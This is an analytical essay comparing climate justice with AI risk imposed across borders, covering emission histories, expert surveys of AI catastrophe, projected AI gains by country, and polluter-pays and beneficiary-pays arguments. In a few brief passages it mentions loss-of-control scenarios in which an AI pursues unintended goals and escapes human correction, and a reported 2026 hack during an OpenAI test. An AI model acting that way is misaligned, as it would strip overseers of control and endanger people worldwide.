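# Climate justice as a model for AI risk imposed across borders

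## How harm and responsibility are spread in climate change and in AI risk

Climate justice is the body of argument, law and diplomacy about who owes what for global warming. It starts from the fact that the countries that released most of the greenhouse gases are generally not the ones that lose most from them. Since the early 1990s, low-lying and poorer states have used this mismatch to demand faster cuts by the big emitters, money, and a hearing in international courts. Artificial intelligence seems to have a similar mismatch. A few countries host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but a bad enough accident or misuse could hurt people everywhere, most of whom had no part in building it. How far the climate demands carry over to AI depends on how alike the two cases are, which is largely a factual question.

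### Emissions and the countries they harm

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and most of it stays there for centuries or millennia, as the data site Voronoi explains. A tonne emitted in Texas therefore warms Tuvalu as much as a tonne emitted in Tuvalu, and a tonne emitted in 1926 still contributes to warming. Because warming depends on the running total, climate scientists use a carbon budget, which is the most carbon dioxide humanity can ever emit and still hold warming to a given level with a given likelihood. The *Summary for Policymakers* from the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, put the whole budget at about 2,900 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), 150 billion tonnes are left and the world will emit 43.3 billion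 this year, so the remaining budget would last about three and a half years at the current rate.

A small group of countries has emitted most of the carbon dioxide. Evans (2026), in *World’s biggest historic polluter*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, counts 2,651 billion tonnes emitted between 1850 and 2025, including from land clearing. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, emitted 542 billion tonnes, a little over a fifth of the total. China emitted 336 billion (13%), the 27 European Union countries together emitted 12%, and Russia emitted 185 billion. The 133 countries that emitted the least, home to more than 3 billion people, have together emitted less than the United States.

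The ranking by cumulative emissions changes over time, however. Carbon Brief's *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* reports that China's cumulative emissions were 41% of the EU's in 1992, the year of the UN climate convention (the UNFCCC), and had overtaken the EU's by the end of 2023. China now produces 32% of the world's annual fossil emissions. Per person, based on current populations, US cumulative emissions are about seven times China's and 25 times India's.

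Small island states are at the other end. The IPCC puts their share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019 at 0.5%, and their share of all greenhouse gases in 2019, excluding land use, at 0.6%. These shares are small partly because the islands have few people. Islanders emitted 4.6 tonnes each in 2019, below the world average of 6.9 but well above the 1.7 tonnes emitted per person in the least developed countries. Their losses are still out of proportion to their emissions. The Global Center on Adaptation, in figures reported in BusinessGhana's *Small islands face outsized climate impacts*, estimates that climate damage across 39 island economies could reach $476 billion by 2050 if they do not adapt faster, which for some of them equals several years of national output.

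### What an AI catastrophe is, and how likely experts think it

An AI catastrophe is very large harm caused by AI or its misuse, whether or not humanity survives. Economists often use a narrower definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently brings global welfare to about zero, and gives climate change and AI as examples of how technology may have raised the odds of one. Most of the AI scenarios that worry governments, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of power grids and banks across a continent, would not meet that definition.

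Researchers usually trace such harm to either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to do damage they lack the skill to do alone, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the software that runs a power grid. Loss of control involves no intent to cause damage. Training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend, and the system acts on them and is too capable for people to stop or correct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which surveys how researchers classify these dangers, describes a similar scheme that places accidents alongside misuse. It also mentions a distinction between decisive risks, where a single event does the damage, and accumulative risks, where smaller harms build up until institutions fail. Accumulative risks would resemble climate change more closely, though much of the public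 debate is about decisive ones.

Harm from AI can cross borders because pathogens travel, software can copy itself easily, and a model in one country can act on computers in another. A 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test was a mild early example. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a career climate campaigner, recalls that many people saw the hack as a warning about autonomous systems, while others replied that the testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards.

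Estimates of how likely the worst outcomes of AI are come from asking people, because there are no past cases to count. In one survey cited by The Texas Orator (2024), the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and almost half of the researchers put it above 10%. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, report a figure of 19% from surveys that asked about humanity losing control of advanced systems, resulting in extinction or something similar. In a 2025 paper on how much society should spend to reduce the danger, the economist Charles I. Jones notes that average answers exceed 10%, depending on the question.

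These numbers deserve some caution. Averages are higher than medians in such surveys because a minority of respondents answer 50% or 90%. Wording also affects the answers. The figure for losing control of AI and dying of it is higher than the figure for things going extremely badly, even though the first outcome is one form of the second and so should be less likely. The surveys also predate the AI systems of 2026. Still, they show that a large share of the people who know the technology do not regard the risk as negligible.

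Others think the danger is real but remote. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent AI problems but must eventually face the existential ones. Politicians' views vary even more. In September 2026, President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

One response to this uncertainty comes from climate economics. Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that climate policy should respond to the "fat tail" of possible outcomes, meaning that extreme results are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. On that view, even a small chance of ruin justifies strong measures. An energy-transition researcher applies the argument to AI in the 2026 Resources article *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and answers the question of likelihood with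 "I don't know". The argument seems sound, but it supports substantial action without specifying how much or who should bear the cost.

### Where the developers are

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. In both countries, the ability to build new models and the knowledge of what those models can and cannot do lie mainly with private laboratories. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. UN Secretary-General António Guterres likewise told the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 14 September 2026 that a small number of companies in a few countries hold the power in this field, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten, yapay zeka alanındaki uçurumun küresel eşitsizlikleri artırabileceği uyarısı*.

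The boundaries are less clear than that. Google's AI unit has its headquarters in London but an American parent. The climate campaigner's essay counts "a handful" of frontier laboratories but "a dozen or two" states that matter, presumably because chips, data centres and regulators matter too. Analysts can say that the United States emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they cannot say what fraction of the world's AI risk it has produced, because AI risk has no unit comparable to the tonne.

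So far as countries can be ranked in frontier AI development, the United States and China come first, as they do in emissions. An exposed country, one that hosts no frontier developer but would suffer from an AI catastrophe, would therefore be negotiating with governments it already knows from the climate talks. The US government announced plans in January 2026 to leave the UNFCCC. Interest in AI among other countries has grown very fast. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate in September 2026, said that only five delegations had raised AI at the UN four years earlier and that 128 did so in 2026 (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Reuters story carried by Dunya News, 2026).

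### Externalities, and the two cases side by side

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who take no part in the decision that causes it and the price does not include their losses. For example, a driver pays for petrol but not for the flood damage that burning it contributes to.

A simple calculation shows why externalities lead to too much risk. Suppose a country gains *B* from an activity that has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, with losses *H* at home and *A* abroad. If the country considers only its own losses, it goes ahead whenever *B* > *pH*. Counting everyone's losses, it should go ahead only when *B* > *p*(*H* + *A*). If the disaster harms everyone equally, the United States, with 4% of the world's population, bears 4% of the losses. A purely self-interested American government would then tolerate a probability of disaster 25 times higher than the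 one at which its gain equals the world's expected losses. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any gains to other countries, which would narrow the gap.

A company may have even less incentive to slow down. The article in Resources argues that without federal rules no single AI company has a reason to do so. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, by a writer who posts as act65, models the problem as a game with two racing developers and humanity as a third party. Each developer gets 4 if it presses on while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both press on and 1 if it alone holds back. Pressing on is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, and humanity gets its worst score. Act65 thinks this makes AI a harder case than climate or fisheries, where a longer view can change what the players want. But the result depends on the scores, and a developer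 that believed the race might well kill its own staff and their families would not score a mutual race at 2. Large emitters face no closely comparable risk.

| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Billions of emitters; the US and China account for a third of CO2 since 1850 | A handful of companies, chiefly in the US and China |
| Victim | Everyone, with outsized losses in countries that emitted little | Potentially everyone, developer countries included |
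| Timing | Already under way; the greatest risks lie decades or centuries ahead | Mostly still to come; within several years in some experts' scenarios |
| Certainty | Direct measurement of gases and temperature | Survey answers from about 5% to 19%; no agreed measure |
| Reversibility | Very slow, since the gas persists; some damage is repairable | From repairable to final, depending on the scenario |

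Climate change and AI risk differ most in how certain we can be about them. The UN Statistics Division's *Climate action* records that the world was about 1.55°C warmer than in pre-industrial times in 2024 and about 1.43°C warmer in 2025, and anyone can check this warming against temperature measurements. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog essay, argues that AI is the harder problem partly because neither a system's capability nor its danger has an objective scale, and because success looks like another year in which nothing happened.

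The writers disagree about reversibility. Second Thoughts says that climate change could not plausibly wipe out all human life, but that AI could. The article in Resources takes seriously the chance that climate change will make the planet uninhabitable, so it calls AI "climate change on steroids", meaning the same kind of danger arriving sooner. The disagreement matters for any payment scheme, because a fund can only help survivors.

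### Three uses of the comparison

People compare AI with climate change for at least three purposes, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Some make a moral argument, which works only if those who cause the danger stand in the same relation to those who suffer it in both cases. Others want to borrow institutions, which makes sense only if states face a similar problem of cooperation. A third group wants to borrow campaign tactics and needs to assume only that voters, companies and governments will behave much as they did before.

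Guterres has made the most prominent version of the moral argument, at least on climate. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku he told island states that they had "done next to nothing to create" the crisis and that the few were inflicting an injustice on them, with the G20 countries responsible for around 80% of emissions, according to Geopolitic.ro's *COP29 climate talks* (2024). At a press conference on 16 September 2026 he named "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, and gave nearly half of his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He grouped the same three threats again at the General Assembly the following week. According to the Reuters story, he compared the two debates directly and said that developing nations should have an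 equal voice in both.

In these remarks, the UN chief borrowed from climate a claim about voice and coordination. He said that AI's risks do not stop at borders and that isolated, unverifiable pauses will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The press reports of that month do not include the other half of the climate case, that those who made the danger owe something to those who did not. He came nearer to it on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems. But his models then were aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These industries all won public trust by answering for their products.

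Rahman's questions about who benefits from AI, who bears its risks and who is accountable when harm occurs are closer to climate justice proper. In a June 2026 essay for The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, Stéphane Chatonsky uses the comparison to make a different moral complaint, that the world is neglecting AI risk. Both are civilisation-scale risks, but the world has built treaties, disclosure rules and large flows of money for climate change and almost nothing for AI. That may be right, but it wouldn't help determine which countries should pay.

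In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the IPCC as a first step in overseeing AI, in a Guardian interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. The UN now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* asks whether a treaty could follow, but is lukewarm about the model. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges governments to submit targets for cutting emissions but not to meet them, and the stricter Kyoto Protocol before it failed to bind the United States. The article also judges that Washington and Beijing may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on carbon.

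Two American law professors, Wiener and Rowell (2025), have brought the comparison into legal scholarship with *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*. Its subtitle includes "Lessons from Climate Change Policy", and the article is closest to this institutional group. The article in Resources also belongs here, and it shows how easily such borrowing can leave out other countries. It recommends a permanent public fund from AI profits, modeled on the oil funds of Alaska and Norway. Because the fund would be national, other countries exposed to the risk would have no claim on it.

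AI campaigners look to the climate movement for tactics. Second Thoughts advised patience, a broad coalition and early small victories. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written three years later from inside the climate movement, focuses more on the movement's mistakes. It argues that climate campaigners treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which the science had never described, that they saw adaptation as surrender, and that they relied on facts and fear when everyday concerns would have moved more people. The essay argues that the last mistake is recurring with AI, and cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 27% about rogue AI. None of this advice depends on who is to blame for the risk, so it could be useful even if the moral comparison between climate change and AI fails.

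The same author acknowledges that the parallel has limits. A handful of laboratories may be easier to deal with than billions of emitters, but persuasion is likely to be harder. "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer", whereas AI's developers do say it could bring benefits on that scale.

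## What countries without frontier developers gain from AI

Island states complain that they did next to nothing to cause climate change and got little of the wealth that came from burning coal and oil. Most countries exposed to AI risk can clearly say that they did little to create it. It is less certain that they gain little from AI, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot trained in California, often for free.

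### Profits and tax revenue

The profits from AI go to shareholders, and the tax on those profits goes mainly to the countries where the companies have their headquarters or book their sales. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 leading AI-related companies that are publicly traded. Eleven are based in the United States and two in China. The other four make chips, or the machines that print them, in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Some exposed countries therefore earn a great deal from frontier AI without hosting a frontier laboratory. Others hold shares in AI companies, as Norway does through its oil fund, which owns more than 1% of all shares in the world's listed companies. Poor countries have few such companies or shares.

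A user in Nairobi who pays for an AI subscription sends money abroad. Kenya can charge value-added tax on the sale, but under the usual rules it can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a taxable presence there, such as an office. Some Kenyans earn wages from frontier development. In 2023, gig workers who labelled training data earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Countries earn more from hardware. According to the World Bank, developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but the largest exporter among them is China, which has frontier developers of its own. The next largest are Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

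### Who uses AI, and what they get from it

Use of AI has spread across countries much faster than the profits from it. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic, and in 2025 more than half the users of four leading chatbots lived in developing countries. These shares are high partly because most people live in those countries, which the World Bank counts as including China. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The low-income figure would be even smaller as a share of the whole population, including people who are offline.

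Those numbers cover one product and are more than a year old, so use has probably grown a good deal. The gap is also narrower among businesses. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and in poorer countries more than half of workers are self-employed.

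Some users gain a lot. In Ghana, an AI tutor that teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, at about $5 a student. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kenyan study in which AI support for clinicians cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 patient visits. It also cites a text-message service whose advice raised farmers' crop yields by 16.6% in one season, compared with those of similar farmers who did not use it.

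These promising results come from pilots, and the benefits often shrink when governments expand them. Evidence is also scarce. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. AI can also do harm, as when a chatbot that advised small businesses in Kenya helped owners who were already doing well but hurt those who were doing poorly, who tended to follow its generic advice even when it did not suit them.

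### Projections of growth

The most useful comparison across countries is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). It starts from an assumed rise in productivity and scales it for each region by the share of jobs that AI can affect and by an index of preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness and low-income countries score 0.35. The paper then enters the results into a model of the world economy with trade and investment. AI raises American productivity over ten years by 4.3% in the higher scenario and 1.5% in the lower one. The table gives the resulting additions to GDP after ten years.

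| Country group | Higher scenario | Lower scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other emerging economies (two groups) | 3.0–3.2% | 1.0–1.1% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Gains from AI track a country's wealth much more closely than whether it builds AI. Europe gains more than China because a larger share of Europeans work in offices and services, where current AI is most useful. Low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, and they start from a far lower income.

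The model has no foreign ownership, so it cannot show profits flowing from Kenya to California. It also has no unemployment, which amounts to assuming that people who lose work to AI find other work. Access to AI is unrestricted in the model. When Cerutti and colleagues instead assume that chip shortages and export controls halve productivity growth from AI in emerging and low-income countries other than China, those countries lose about one percentage point of GDP on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries.

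Two other studies reach similar conclusions. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, looked at 56 economies and 16 industries and expect generative AI to widen income gaps between countries in the near term. In an OECD paper, *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues stress that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains occur. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three studies rely heavily on which kinds of work AI can do now. If AI becomes good at manual work, for instance through robots, all three could be wrong.

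For sub-Saharan Africa, Schindler and colleagues use a simpler method. To estimate the productivity gain for the whole economy, they multiply the share of tasks AI can affect in each sector by the rate at which firms adopt it and the saving on each task, then weight the result by the sector's size. They convert this to a GDP gain by dividing it by one minus capital's share of national income, because higher productivity attracts investment. In their figures, this roughly doubles the gain.

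Under current conditions, AI would add a total of 0.2% to the region's productivity and 0.4% to its GDP over a decade. The better-known figure of about 4% of GDP comes from a high-adoption scenario, which assumes that AI reaches more sectors (adding 0.3 percentage points to productivity), that African adoption catches up with that of richer regions (another 0.8 points) and that AI substantially improves farming (another 0.8). About half the region's people lack reliable electricity, so the 4% is better read as a possible result of a successful development programme than as a forecast.

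GDP is also an imperfect measure of what a country gains. Nearly half of the 4% comes from added capital, and if foreigners own the data centres, part of the return will leave the region. But GDP also misses most of the value of a free chatbot to its user. I would not guess the net error from these figures alone, so I consider them rough.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more hopeful. It says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve power, internet access, skills and institutions. The Bank mainly means expertise. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes generations, and AI could supply some of what they know much sooner. The claim would be implausible for income, because fitting a century of growth at 4.1% a year into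 ten years would require growth of almost 50% a year. In the Bank's most optimistic growth scenario, AI raises annual growth from 4.1% to only 4.9% in developing countries, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Over ten years, that would add about 8% to output in developing countries and 26% in advanced ones.

A study for the African Development Bank by the consulting firm Bazara Tech puts Africa's possible gain from AI at up to $1 trillion by 2035, or nearly a third of the continent's current output, according to TechAfrica News (2025). That is several times the IMF's best case for sub-Saharan Africa, and it depends on "inclusive deployment" of AI, which is in doubt.

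### Costs short of catastrophe

AI also harms exposed countries in ordinary ways, most visibly through lost service jobs. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. But the jobs at risk in poorer countries are unusually valuable. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Call centres and back-office work have played a similar role in India and the Philippines.

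The evidence of losses so far is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, and monthly listings in South Asia have dropped by about 20% for white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. But a study of job postings in 84 economies found a clear decline after ChatGPT's release only in rich countries, and some research suggests AI could increase outsourcing by making outsourced workers more productive. Even if the total effect is small, the losses and gains go to different people, such as a clerk in Manila who loses a job and a farmer who gets a better weather forecast.

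Fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks are harder to count. Poorer countries often have weaker defences against them. In 2025, for example, Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million. When governments come to rely on foreign AI services, the supplier and its government can also use that reliance to pressure them.

### Fossil fuels and the right to develop

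Poor countries also gained from fossil fuels, including those that other countries burned. They imported fertiliser made with natural gas, medicines, cheap manufactured goods and eventually mobile phones, and they sold crops and minerals to economies that ran on coal and oil. Average life expectancy in Africa rose from under 40 years in 1950 to over 60 today, partly thanks to technology from industrial countries. Critics sometimes count such gains against poor countries' climate claims. But poor countries paid for most of what they imported, and buying these goods did not mean agreeing to climate damage such as drought. The gains weaken the claim that poor countries got nothing from fossil fuels, but the complaint about harm remains.

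Developing countries also claimed a right to grow richer. The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986, with only the United States voting against it. Six years later, countries accepted in the UNFCCC that developing countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their people's needs. The philosopher Henry Shue gave the idea a moral basis in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), arguing that it is unfair to ask poor people to give up emissions they need to live so that rich people can keep their comforts.

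The right to develop conflicts less with AI safety than with limits on emissions. Every tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of a shared budget, but a Ghanaian pupil who practises algebra with a chatbot adds almost nothing to the chance of catastrophe. Building frontier AI does add to it, but hardly any exposed country could afford to build it. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. A right to develop is therefore more likely to mean a right of access to AI, and to come up in disputes over export controls and prices.

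If developer countries slowed frontier development for safety's sake, poor countries would lose less than the total benefit of AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that they do not need large models or big data centres to benefit. If so, much of their gain can come from existing systems, while the greatest danger comes from more capable ones that companies have yet to build. Poor countries would still lose something from a slowdown, because developers usually make small models by adapting large ones, and a frontier system today may later become a cheap tutor.

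AI also differs from climate change in timing. Poor countries had decades of vaccines and trade before the worst climate damage. An AI catastrophe could come before AI tutors and crop advice have spread beyond pilot projects. Exposed countries would then have gained little, even if the optimistic long-run projections were right.

### Gains, risks and having a say

The small size of a country's gain from AI matters morally when compared with the risk that comes with it. A small gain is not unfair in itself. Nobody owes Malawi a share of every invention, and a gain of 0.4% would be welcome if it carried no risk.

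A rough calculation shows how the size of the income gain from AI affects how much risk is worth accepting for it. Studies of pay in dangerous jobs suggest that people in rich countries will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for very roughly a tenth of a year's income. If AI raised someone's income by 5.4% for forty years, as in the higher American projection, the gain would be worth about two years' income and would make up for a 2.2% risk of death. On the same scale, the 2.7% gain projected for low-income countries would make up for a 1.1% risk, and sub-Saharan Africa's 0.4% gain under current conditions would make up for a 0.16% risk. If the true extinction risk were 1.5%, an American could reasonably accept it in exchange for the gain, but someone in a low-income country could not. At 5%, the median researcher's figure for an extremely bad outcome, the gain would be too small for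 either of them.

The calculation leaves out people not yet born and any lives that AI might save, which could be many. Poor people may also accept more risk for a given percentage rise in income. The calculation does show that unequal gains matter most when the risk is moderate, because almost everyone comes out ahead if the risk is tiny and almost nobody does if it is large.

On present evidence, most low-income countries, including much of sub-Saharan Africa, have gained little from AI. That is not true of rich exposed countries, which can expect to gain more than China does, and it is clearly not true of the Netherlands or Taiwan. Middle-income countries fall in between, and India and the Philippines could gain a lot or a little depending on what happens to their service exports. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (Schindler, Spatafora and Tiffin, 2026) argues that choices in African governments,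 schools, farms and firms will decide the region's outcome, not Silicon Valley. That is plausible for the gains, but African school and farm policies will do little to change the risk.

A country can gain a great deal from AI and still have a complaint about the risk, because its government can refuse the benefits by banning chatbots but cannot refuse an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes human control. Using the technology is therefore weak evidence of consent to the danger. More than 80 countries have published national AI strategies, which shows that they want AI, but not that they accept how fast a few companies are making it more powerful. Requiring every country's consent would let any one country block the technology for all the others, so the complaint supports a right to be heard more readily than a veto. The Netherlands has this complaint as much as Malawi does, but only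 Malawi can add that it gets almost nothing in return for the risk.

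## Moral grounds for making those who create a danger pay

Exposed countries may want money as well as a hearing, and for that they need a reason why one country should pay for a danger that another faces. Philosophers have worked on this question for climate change since the early 1990s. *Climate justice* (Deva, 2024), a report by the UN's expert on the right to development, starts from the rule that neighbours should not harm each other through global warming and should remedy any harm in proportion to their part in it. Philosophers usually call the second half of this rule the polluter pays principle. Many add that those who gained from pollution, or those who can best afford it, should pay.

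### Paying for what one caused

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue bases his argument on a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. The rule gives people a reason to make fewer messes, and it is also fair. Someone who keeps the benefit of an activity and leaves the costs to others "without their consent" has gained at their expense, so they may later demand that he carry extra burdens at least large enough to cancel his advantage. Shue considers this rule stronger than the one rich countries adopted through the OECD in 1974, which he reads as covering only future pollution.

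*In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) turns the idea into a formula. A country's emission debt is the sum, over all past years, of *e* − *sE*, where *e* is the amount of gas the country emitted that year that is still in the air, *E* is the same figure for the world, and *s* is the country's share of world population. If a country has 5% of the world's people and emits 20% of the gas in some year, it adds 15% of that year's remaining gas to its debt. Countries in debt would receive smaller emission allowances than their share of world population would give them, until their debt reached zero.

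Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Caney (2005) argues in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* that emitters can still pay as a group for the warming they cause as a group, each in proportion to its emissions.

That reply depends on being able to measure emissions in tonnes. AI has so few developers that investigators might well trace a disaster to a single model, but before a disaster there is no unit for dividing responsibility among them. The computing power used in training is a poor substitute, because a small model built to design pathogens could be more dangerous than a large one with good safeguards. Neumayer's equal share also has no obvious counterpart in AI. A fair quota of emissions makes sense because everyone needs to emit something, but it is hard to see why anyone should have a quota of catastrophic risk.

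Caney also asks who the polluter is, since individuals, companies, states and international bodies all contribute to warming. For AI, the natural answer is the company, and its government is answerable for what it allowed.

### What emitters and AI developers knew

Most people who burned coal before the 1980s did not know they were warming the planet. Svante Arrhenius had described the effect in 1896, but Neumayer dates public awareness to the mid-1980s, and Caney uses 1990. Billing people for damage they could not have foreseen seems harsh.

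Shue thinks the objection from ignorance confuses punishment with responsibility. In his view, it would be unfair to charge factory owners double or triple damages if they did not know they were causing harm, but fair to charge them for the damage itself, because otherwise other people have to clean up after them. Caney was not persuaded, and asked in 2005 why ignorance should rule out a penalty but not an obligation to pay for the damage.

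Caney returned to the problem in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (2010). Making emitters pay only from 1990, when everyone arguably knew of the harm, leaves out earlier emissions. Expecting them to have been careful once they had reason to suspect harm would cover some of those emissions, but Caney sees no obvious way to decide how much less a person who suspected should pay than one who knew. Emitters carried on after they learned the facts, so they would probably have done the same had they learned earlier. Caney refuses to make them pay on that ground, because they never had the chance to act rightly.

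Caney's own solution starts from an imaginary case. Suppose stepping on a certain spot hurts someone on the other side of the world, and the walker could not have known. Making him pay seems unfair, but he has much less to complain about if each step also benefited him. Caney concludes that ignorant emitters should pay, but only up to the amount they gained.

AI developers cannot plead ignorance in this way. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, decades before anyone could build one that might. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the industry disagreed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But if disaster came, a developer that had heard the warning and rejected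 it would have been mistaken rather than excusably ignorant.

Developers know only that they *might* cause a catastrophe, so they resemble Caney's emitter who only suspected harm. Everyday cases suggest that this uncertainty should reduce what they owe by little or nothing. A drunk driver who hits someone has to pay in full, even though he knew he would probably get home safely. A reduction might be fair where the evidence of danger was weak, but a developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in ten can hardly claim that it was.

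If a company owes more because it warned of a danger, its lawyers will advise silence, and exposed countries will learn less about it. Shue's version of the principle avoids this problem because the basic amount owed doesn't depend on what the payer knew. That is harsh on a Victorian mill owner who didn't know that burning coal would warm the climate, but it seems right for AI.

Developers can also argue that a less careful rival would have built the same system anyway. Caney would not charge emitters for what they would have done, and by the same reasoning a hypothetical rival should not excuse developers. The argument might still show that a careful company made the best choice available, but the company could owe something even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing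 wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture.

### Debts of the dead

Many of the people who caused climate change are dead, but the rapid growth of emissions makes this less important. According to figures Caney cites, half of the carbon released from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 came after the mid-1970s. However, Page (2011) points out in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* that more than 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide were emitted before 1990, and a rule that starts in 1990 leaves nobody to pay for those emissions.

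One could treat the country as the polluter, since Britain burned coal in 1850 and still exists. Neumayer observes that most young Germans seem to accept that their country is responsible for Nazi crimes, although nobody can blame them personally. He adds that emissions are in no way comparable to genocide. But making the country pay means charging living taxpayers, who never voted for the past emissions. As Caney says, people do not normally inherit their grandparents' debts. Borders and regimes also change, so some of the states that polluted no longer exist.

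Shue replies that the living are not "completely unrelated" to earlier generations. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised. This is a good reason for Belgium to pay, but it is based on who benefited from the pollution rather than who caused it.

AI does not have this problem yet. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and the people who run them are alive. Taxpayers in a country that develops AI may never have approved of what the companies do, but American voters can still change their country's AI policy, whereas no living Briton can change how much coal Britain burned in 1850. The problem could appear later, because a disaster in 2070 might involve techniques from firms that closed decades before. That is a reason to collect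 money early, while those who would owe it still exist.

### Paying for what one gained

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, defends the view that those who profit from a wrong they took no part in should carry much of the cost of climate change. He calls the best version of this view "unjust enrichment". In the 2011 article, he compares rich countries to people who receive interest on stolen property, since they took more than their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. On this view, the beneficiary's duty ends when the victim has recovered the loss or the gain has run out, whichever comes first. The duty applies even if the original polluters were ignorant or are now dead.

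Caney's objection adapts an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Who is born depends on which couples conceive and exactly when, and both would have been different without the industrial revolution. None of today's Belgians would have existed, so nobody can say that industry made any of them better off than they would otherwise have been.

Page answers that Belgium would exist either way, and that one can trace the benefits without asking how the lives of the people who now hold them would otherwise have gone. That answer seems good enough for a rule about states. It is harder to separate the wealth that came from emissions from the wealth a country would have had anyway. Neumayer cites a comparison of 11 world regions in which past fossil emissions per person accounted for two-thirds of the differences in income per person in 1990, but we can't tell from this correlation how rich Belgium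 would be without coal.

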